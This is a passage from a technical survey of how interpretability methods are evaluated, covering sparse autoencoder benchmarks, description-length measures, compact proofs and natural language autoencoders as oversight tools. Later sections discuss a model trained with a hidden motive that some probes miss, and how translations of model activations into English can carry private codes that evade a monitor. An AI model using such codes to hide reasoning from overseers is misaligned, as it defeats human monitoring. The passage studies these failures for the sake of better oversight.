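Researchers know that reconstruction is a weak test and use others beside it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, gathered eight measures into what became the standard suite and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Three of the measures matter most here:

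- Sparse probing takes the one feature (or the few features) most associated with a known concept, such as a profession or a language, and tests how accurately it picks out the texts that have it.
- Causal editing, with a test called RAVEL, copies some feature strengths from one word to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving its belief that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of "cause" (the intended change happened) and "isolation" (nothing else changed).
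- Automated interpretability tests whether a language model can predict from a feature's written label where the feature is active.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were slightly worse at reconstruction but clearly better at separating concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether an SAE could pass these tests without having learned much. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the directions could change without limit, but the encoder weights, which determine what each feature responds to, were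 random. The table gives results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

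The headline comparison uses the best handicapped version on each measure. The scores are 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. No single handicapped version comes that close on all four measures. The one that nearly ties on probing is far behind on reconstruction and editing.

Random directions probably do as well as they do because there are so many to choose from. An arbitrary set of 160 directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 7% of the variance. An encoder that can pick a suitable 160 out of 73,728 captures far more, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that their handicapped SAEs mostly learn to make this selection. Probing may benefit similarly, because a few of the tens of thousands of features will match a given concept by luck.

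The scores are close partly because a useless dictionary would still get about 0.5 on both probing and editing. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so with one feature the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the version with nearly random directions is 0.16 above, more than a quarter less. On editing, an edit that changed nothing would get full marks for isolation and none for cause, which averages to 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one handicapped dictionary explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. A tie that close to 0.5 is very weak evidence, but the tie at 0.72 in Gemma is harder to dismiss.

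"Nearly random" also overstates how random the second version is. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues' test with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, supports their case better than their headline results do. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell much less, to 0.64 and 0.68.

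They also trained each version three times. Across layers, models and handicaps, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per version, the tests would miss some real differences, so the nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the versions performed equally well. TopK had succeeded in the artificial test, but on real activations its handicapped versions scored close to the fully trained one, as with the other types.

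### Features of an untrained model

A more drastic control randomises the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, explained variance and the features' interpretability scores were close to those for the real models. Interpretability scores did drop to about chance when every occurrence of a word was given a new random input, so that no word had a stable representation.

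Their tentative explanation is that text is already sparse. A word like "serendipitous" appears rarely, and a network with random weights largely preserves that sparsity. An SAE can then find features that describe the text but have little to do with anything the model learned. An overseer who sees a well-labelled feature for legal vocabulary can't tell from the label whether it reflects something the model learned or only the text.

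Defenders replied quickly in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter pointed out that features responding to a single token are the easiest to label and that the sample features shown for random models were all of this kind. Another bet that the evaluation methods greatly overrated features from random models. Commenters also recalled that Bricken and colleagues had run this control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Apart from the single-token features, Bricken's team could make little sense of what they found.

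Measurements by Heap and colleagues support the defenders. They calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in the random copies it stays low. So SAEs find something in a trained model that isn't in a random one, and the usual average scores don't reflect it. The gap in interpretability between trained and random models also narrowed as model size increased, which is unfortunate because overseers care mostly about large models.

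### How far the tests themselves can be trusted

If the scores of a trained SAE and a handicapped one differ by 0.03, it matters whether the test can detect a difference that small. Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, examined six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

In the audit, Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, to see how much the score varied by chance. Chanin then took 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data and compared each score with the true quality of the dictionary (here, how closely its entries match the true concepts). Finally, Chanin tracked scores during training, reasoning that a good measure should rise as an SAE improves and separate better SAEs from worse ones.

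Two of the tests remove features and measure the effect on a simple classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that mixes up two things, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing the features for one fixes the problem. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the test ranks SAEs in the order of their true quality, and −1 means the reverse order.

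| Test | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.70 (artificial version) |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 (artificial version) |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | untestable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | untestable |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.031 | 0.65 |
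| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. Even with 10 features removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP did not correlate with true quality at its standard setting of 10 features. At 500 features the correlation was 0.60, but it rose to 0.71 when the categories were concepts that the dictionaries were too small to contain, so TPP must reflect something else. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

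Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test, but its scores can approach the maximum even when an SAE's entries don't closely match the true concepts. In the artificial version, when a probe could use 16 features, almost every SAE identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between the SAEs' entries and the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known concepts, because both need a real language model or real text.

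The tests separate very different SAEs fairly well and similar ones badly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and the 113-dataset probes with one and five features. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the suite, which helps explain why researchers keep optimising it. These results all come from one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

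Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing, where a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least about 0.035. Their gap of 0.03 is smaller than that, though they averaged over three trainings, which reduces the noise. The trained SAE may have learned little that the handicapped one lacks, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect what it learned. Either way, the score doesn't prove that the SAE found the model's concepts or that it failed to find them. Both Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues present their results as criticism of the measures and don't conclude that SAEs fail.

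A clear win over the baselines would be better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and comparing them on every measure used to argue for it. Repeated training also matters, because scores can vary much more between training runs than between repeated tests of the same SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on the 113-dataset probes and RAVEL over five separate trainings, and one of its SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.009 on RAVEL's combined score. In Chanin's audit, rerunning the test on a single SAE gave a standard deviation of 0.001.

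## How many bits does an explanation of a model take?

L0 counts every active feature equally, whether the dictionary has a hundred entries or a billion, so a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation can get a perfect L0. Counting bits avoids this problem, because picking one entry out of a hundred takes about 7 bits and picking one out of a billion takes about 30.

The count rests on a principle from statistics called minimum description length (MDL), which prefers whichever explanation makes the whole message shortest:

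$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The last term is the length of the corrections a receiver needs to recover the actual data from the explanation. Statisticians call the explanation and its corrections together a two-part code.

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an overseer wants to send the answers to a colleague. Sending them at one bit each takes 1,000 bits. The rule "yes if the question is in English" might take 50 bits to write down and match all but 10 of the answers. Identifying those 10 exceptions among the 1,000 answers takes another $\log_2 \binom{1000}{10}$, or about 78 bits, for a total of 128. A more elaborate rule that matches every answer but takes 140 bits to write down would make the message longer. The colleague can recover every answer from the simple rule and its list of exceptions, but someone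 who reads only the rule will be wrong about those 10.

### The bits in an SAE's message

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the principle to SAEs. They set a tolerance for error and, among the SAEs that meet it, choose the one with the shortest description, which they call the MDL-SAE. A rough upper limit on the message for one token is

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength. For every active feature, the sender spends $\log_2 D$ bits on which feature it is and $B$ bits on how strong it is.

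Their example is a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. They compare this with two extremes. One is to send the raw activation, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits for each of its 768 numbers. The other is a dictionary with one entry for every possible input, so that exactly one feature is active for each input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary needs $50{,}257^{128}$ entries.

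The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for that last case seems to be a mistake. The formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to the logarithm of the dictionary's size, which is 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits. Multiplying the two instead gives 13,993.

| What the sender transmits | Active features | Bits in the paper | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible input | 1 | 13,993 | 2,006 |
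| Raw activation | 768 numbers | 5,376 | 5,376 |

The SAE still has the shortest message, but the next shortest is now 1.4 times as long instead of almost four times. The other two switch order. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variance while they treat the alternatives as lossless.

The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Including them would favor the SAE, because nobody could send a dictionary with more than $10^{600}$ entries. The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the savings exceed the size of its dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella.

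### Features that a reader can take one at a time

A compressed computer file is short, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of several features together must be roughly the explanations of the separate features put together:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ and $e$ is the explanation. "Blue" and "ball" combine in this way, but "toy" and "gun" don't, because a toy gun isn't a gun. Without this property, a reader would have to learn how features change each other's meaning, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs.

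Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an SAE meets the requirement automatically because its decoder only adds up directions. But the meanings of those directions may not add up the way the vectors do. A raw activation is also a sum of vectors, one per neuron, and they count it as independently additive in the GPT-2 comparison, even though elsewhere in the paper they describe such activations as too entangled to interpret. Only a test with readers could settle whether someone who understands two features separately also understands an activation that contains both.

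The requirement does have a clear effect on the bit count, because features that a reader takes separately also have separate codes. If a feature is active with probability $p$, saying whether it is active takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, a quantity known as entropy. The length of the message is the sum over features, leaving aside the strengths.

This matters for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. In a simple case they analyse, 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about food. One dictionary could have two entries, "French" and "food". Another could have three entries that never occur together, for texts that are only French, only about food, or both. The two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally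 well.

| Share of texts that are both | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated concepts) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is always lower for the split dictionary, since a text that is both French and about food needs one active entry instead of two. The bit count is lower only when the two concepts occur together often enough to offset the bits added by the extra entry.

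The difference in bits comes entirely from coding each feature separately. A code that used the correlation would need 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second with either dictionary, because both dictionaries carry the same information. Minimizing description length therefore favors dictionaries whose entries are close to statistically independent. Such entries are easier to consider one at a time, but they needn't match anyone's concepts. In the second case, the shorter dictionary has an entry for French food writing but none for French in general.

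Related concepts can also form a tree. If "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the sender can skip "bird" whenever "animal" is off. With animals in 10% of texts and birds in 2%, the tree takes 0.541 bits per text, against 0.544 for separate entries for birds and other animals. The tree uses slightly fewer bits but raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.12, so anyone who minimizes L0 will reject it, even though people often organize concepts this way.

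Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths, using about 5 bits for each active feature's strength. When few features were active, the dictionary had to be large, so naming the features took many bits, and the features resembled whole digits from the data. When many were active, their strengths took up most of the description, and the features were small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share. People would probably choose strokes too. But the researchers judged the features by looking at pictures of a sample of them, and every reader already has the concept of a stroke.

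### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. A curve's orientation, for instance, can be any angle in a full circle, and an SAE represents it with many features that each respond to a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together. One block can then represent all the angles. The block is active when a curve is present, and the numbers inside it give the orientation.

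To compare blocks with SAEs, they count four costs:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The number of bits per token is the sum of four terms. The first term counts the bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The second and third count the bits for the numbers $z$ inside those blocks and for the corrections to the remaining error $r$, both to within a tolerance $\delta$. The fourth counts the bits needed to describe the dictionary $D$, spread over $N$ tokens.

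Blocks make the first term much smaller for a given number of directions. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. An SAE that chose the same number of directions individually, 48 out of 24,576, would need 497 bits.

The corrections can also take many bits. Reducing an error of variance $\sigma^2$ to $\delta$ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits per dimension. If the 7% of variance that the GPT-2 SAE misses were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, reducing it to 1% would take about 1,080 bits. Adding these to the SAE's 1,405 bits would bring its message to about 2,485 bits, compared with 2,006 for the one-entry-per-input code.

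Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They set the main error tolerance at 20% of the variance, because errors of that size barely affected image classification and segmentation, although they did make depth estimation worse. When the directions within a block were at right angles, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. These descriptions were shorter than an SAE's at every dictionary size and number of active blocks tested. When the directions were learned freely, the best block size was one to three dimensions, where a block of one is an ordinary feature. The differences near the optimum are small, and Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any exact block size. Blocks with room for up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

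In an artificial test with known shapes, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while a TopK SAE recovered 53%. This is better evidence than the MNIST pictures that a shorter description can also be correct, though the test data consisted of exactly the kind of shapes that blocks assume.

With blocks, the reader has fewer items to interpret, but each takes more work. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues had to compute new axes and colour parts of images by their position in the block before they could tell what the block's numbers meant.

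### Describing the computation

These counts all describe activations, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the parameters a model uses on a given input. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices that each read from one direction and write to another. A separate network estimates which of these simpler matrices the model needs for each token. The description lists them, much as an SAE's message lists active features.

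A version of the giant dictionary loophole exists here too. Someone could invent one piece per training input, each reproducing the right output for its own input, and every description would then list a single piece. To prevent this, VPD requires the output to stay the same when an adversary removes any combination of unneeded pieces. The invented pieces fail this test because pieces meant for other inputs interfere when the adversary leaves them in. The safeguard worked only partly on a language model with 67 million parameters. After searching for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the adversary had changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2.

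*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the length of such a description "merely a proxy measure", because simple pieces may interact in complicated ways even when the list of them is short. It treats finding a general measure of a computation's simplicity as an open problem.

For the whole computation, Gauderis and colleagues add up the two parts of an explanation's length described earlier and call the total compositional description length:

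$$L(M, I) = L^{\text{rep}}(M) + L^{\text{int}}(M, I)$$

$L^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the structure of the model $M$, meaning its components and how they connect. $L^{\text{int}}$ is the number of bits needed to match those components to human concepts under an interpretation $I$.

Only the matching cost comes from translation. The structural cost covers only restating the network as a set of smaller parts, so it would be the same if the receiver were another program. By this accounting, all 1,405 bits of the GPT-2 message are structural. The receiver learns from them that feature 17,203 has a strength of, say, 5, but not that the feature stands for legal clauses.

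An explanation can get longer even when its description of the model's structure gets shorter. Suppose a new way of dividing up a model saves 1,000 bits of structure but produces components that take 1,500 more bits to match to a reader's concepts. The explanation is now 500 bits longer, but a researcher who measures only structure would report a saving of 1,000 bits. Gauderis and colleagues prove that, in general, compressing the structure shortens the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the matching.

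They describe the matching cost as less explored than the structural one and don't quantify it, because that would require human judgement. Instead, they suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to find simple, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If this code ranks structures in the same order as the true matching cost, compression under it is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But checking that condition would require measuring the matching cost for at least some readers. Expressing it in bits is harder still. A code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, so someone would have to specify how likely a given reader is to think of each concept.

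### Measuring an explanation by what it can prove

An explanation that captures how a network works should make it easier to prove facts about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer has to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and on average they are right on 99.92% of inputs. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

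A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. The longest proof runs the network on every input. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once, but they have to assume the worst case wherever the explanation is inexact.

Gross and colleagues measure understanding by unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure the proof relies on is correct. Checking every input assumes no structure, so it leaves one value for each pair of input and possible answer, or 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰ values.

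| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Analyse the network's pathways separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also avoid checking numbers three at a time | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The first use of the explanation reduces the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. After that, guaranteed accuracy falls quickly for a small further reduction in work, and some of the other short proofs guarantee 28% or less. The number of unexplained dimensions also drops sharply at the first step and changes little afterwards. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, though they call the correlation only suggestive. For several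 kinds of short proof, the guarantee was also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle is that small errors compound. If a proof approximates several matrices that the network multiplies together, it has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so the guarantee can become worthless even when the actual error is tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but report no known way to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

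A proof covers rare inputs that a test sample might miss, which makes it attractive for oversight. But a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the networks actually get about 13,000 wrong. Unexplained dimensionality is also a poor measure of how easily people can follow an explanation. It counts free parameters, and an explanation with few of them could still be very hard to understand. Gross and colleagues add that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

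### Counting surprises

ARC, the group behind the thought experiment about the guarded diamond, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by assuming that parts of a system are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For example, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, then revise the estimate if someone finds further structure.

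ARC scores a heuristic explanation in bits by adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains given the explanation. The first term counts the things in the explanation that "just work out" for no apparent reason. This is close to a two-part code, with the network's behaviour as the data.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that takes eight on/off inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. It has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

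| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| + a pattern in the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| + every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so each takes one bit. An OR gate returns TRUE for three of its four input combinations, which lowers the bits per output to $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415. The pattern in the NOT gates covers 15 pairs of matching connections and takes 15 bits to describe. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The last step takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and shows that one half is the exact opposite of the other. One half must therefore be TRUE, so the outputs need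 no more bits.

The pattern in the NOT gates accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the full explanation, but finding it reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who judged unfinished explanations by their length would have little reason to keep the pattern.

The number of bits also depends on what the receiver expects. Telling the receiver that the final gate is an OR takes one bit if they thought AND and OR were equally likely, and four bits if they thought all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely. For a real network, someone has to choose such expectations for every part.

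A researcher at ARC has since described a plan to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by working from its weights, without needing to observe a failure. ARC already has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than random sampling, when averaged over possible weights. Using the structure that a network acquires in training is harder, and the researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case. If the plan worked, overseers could get predictions about untried inputs without any translation into human concepts, because the explanation would remain a mathematical object.

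### Do people understand shorter explanations better?

The main reason to expect this, given by Gauderis and colleagues, is that the regularities a model uses to do a task are often ones people use to understand the same task. Stripping away everything else should therefore reveal familiar concepts. Their argument builds on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour. The strokes in MNIST and the simple method of the number-comparing networks both fit this view.

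A much shorter message than the SAE's can give the receiver every activation without explaining what any of them means. In the GPT-2 example, the 1,999-bit index identifies the 128 tokens of the input. A receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could run the model on those tokens and rebuild all 128 activations at that layer exactly, at 15.6 bits each, which is 90 times shorter than the SAE's message. Sending the copy of GPT-2 takes bits too, but like the SAE's dictionary, it adds almost nothing per activation once the sender has used it often enough. Independent additivity rules this message out, because the effect of one word on an activation depends on the other words. SAE features are therefore readable more because of this extra requirement than because their descriptions are short. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that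 treating the whole model as a single step, an even more extreme case, conveys nothing about how it computes.

Bits are also only one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish them from the number of entities in an explanation and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They regard the right choice for interpretability as an open question. In the GPT-2 example, the dictionary with one entry per input has the fewest active features, but the SAE takes the fewest bits. Program length can also be misleading. The shortest program that produces a random string is about as long as the string, but as the researcher at ARC notes, "it's random" describes everything important about it.

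People also need time and background knowledge to use a short message. The 23-bit explanation of the circuit is enough for someone who knows that negating an AND gives an OR of the negated inputs. Anyone else has to work out that rule or check the 256 cases. Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model humans poorly.

A direct test would be to give people explanations of different lengths but equal accuracy and compare how well the people predict the model. None of the bit counts above comes with such a test, so they are better evidence about compression than about understanding.

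Like average error, average length gives almost no weight to rare concepts. If the concept "nobody will check this code" is active on one input in a thousand, saying whether it is active takes only about 0.011 bits per input on average, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 1,405-bit message. On the inputs where it is active, saying so takes about 10 bits, because it is unexpected. An overseer who looked at each message's length would have a better chance of noticing the concept, though 10 extra bits are still easy to miss among 1,405.

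## How much is lost when activations are put into plain English?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need the labelling step that SAE features do. Their score depends on how much of an activation a decoder can recover from the English alone.

### Training an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with three copies of the language model they want to interpret. The first is unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The second becomes the verbalizer. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, replacing the numbers that normally represent a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The third copy, cut off after the layer that supplied the activation, becomes the reconstructor. It receives the snippets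 inside another fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the estimate, training tries to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model. The verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a model predicting the next words must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to write each list from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Explained variance is then typically 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage the verbalizer is imitating guesses that Opus 4.5 made from the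 text alone, without access to the activation.

The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error on each one sets the reward. If the errors are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, training makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. Reinforcement learning is needed because choosing a word is a discrete step, so the researchers can't trace the error back through the text as they would through an SAE. The reconstructor trains on the same pairs of text and activation. Each doubling of training steps adds about the same amount of explained variance, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8 with descriptions of under 500 tokens.

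The penalty that keeps the text readable is the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Gibberish that the reconstructor could decode would get a high reward but also a high penalty, because the warm-started verbalizer would almost never write it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance kept rising.

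### What the score covers

Before comparing the two vectors, researchers scale both to length 1, so the squared error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an angle of about 22 degrees between original and reconstructed activations for a released NLA that reads the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. That angle corresponds to a squared error of 0.146. If the variance of the activations around their average were 0.6 (an invented figure), explained variance would be 1 − 0.146/0.6, or 0.76.

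This is the most literal measure of translation loss so far, because a person can read the exact text being scored. An explained variance of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation in the activations couldn't be recovered from the English. Comparing this with an SAE's 0.85 is risky, since an SAE passes on feature strengths as exact numbers, and the models, layers and scaling usually differ too. But the scaling used here probably keeps massive activations from inflating the score as they did for the SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B.

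An English description can take more bits than the GPT-2 SAE's message. At a loss of 3 nats per token, an efficient code for text uses about 4.3 bits per token, so a 500-token description would take about 2,200 bits, compared with 1,405 for the SAE's message. A description could also quote the input instead of interpreting the activation, much like the message that identified GPT-2's 128 input tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some verbatim quotation, but they train on passages longer than the maximum description length, so a description can't copy the whole passage.

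Each NLA reads one layer at one token. Denamganaï points out that attention can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones without passing it through the activation that the NLA reads. The choice of layer also matters. In a Claude model trained to have a hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA just before the midpoint mentioned the motive, but those from an NLA at two-thirds depth didn't. The scaling also discards the activation's length, so two activations that point in the same direction get the same description even if one is ten times as long.

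### Is the English a private code?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a code that only the reconstructor could decode. They altered the descriptions and measured how much explained variance fell. It fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French, and these drops didn't grow during training. It fell much more when they condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

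Denamganaï got a similar result by having a language model from outside the pair rewrite the descriptions. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation would. Scrambling the word order moved it 15.2% as far. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than a quarter as far as the substitution would, and readers can't tell from the text which rewrites these are.

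These tests can detect a code that depends on wording or order, but they would miss one that depends on meaning. For example, if a sentence about the weather stood for "rabbit", its French translation could still stand for "rabbit".

A better test for such a code is to give the text to a reader that never trained with the verbalizer. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a separate language model only the NLA's description and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. The model chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time with the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, so much of the content must be ordinary English.

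In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the same four NLAs by doing arithmetic on activations. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and had the verbalizer describe the result. The descriptions contained the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. They included the fourth word nearly as often (77% to 82%) when descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned it. If the descriptions were a private code, they would be unlikely to show this pattern, though single words are an easy case.

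But standard training can produce this kind of code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on template stories and market scenes in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For the affected parts of the template, the original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the claims, while an independently trained one relied on 8% to 23%. The independent reconstructor still relied on true claims, so it wasn't just worse overall. One code used a detail that the activation could not have contained.

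Denamganaï describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that comes closest to such a swap for released NLAs. Anurin gave the descriptions from one open model's NLA to another model's reconstructor, which lost roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had gained. The lost part could be a private convention or real content specific to one model. Hidden codes therefore seem rare in the released NLAs, but the French test is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

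### True themes, false details

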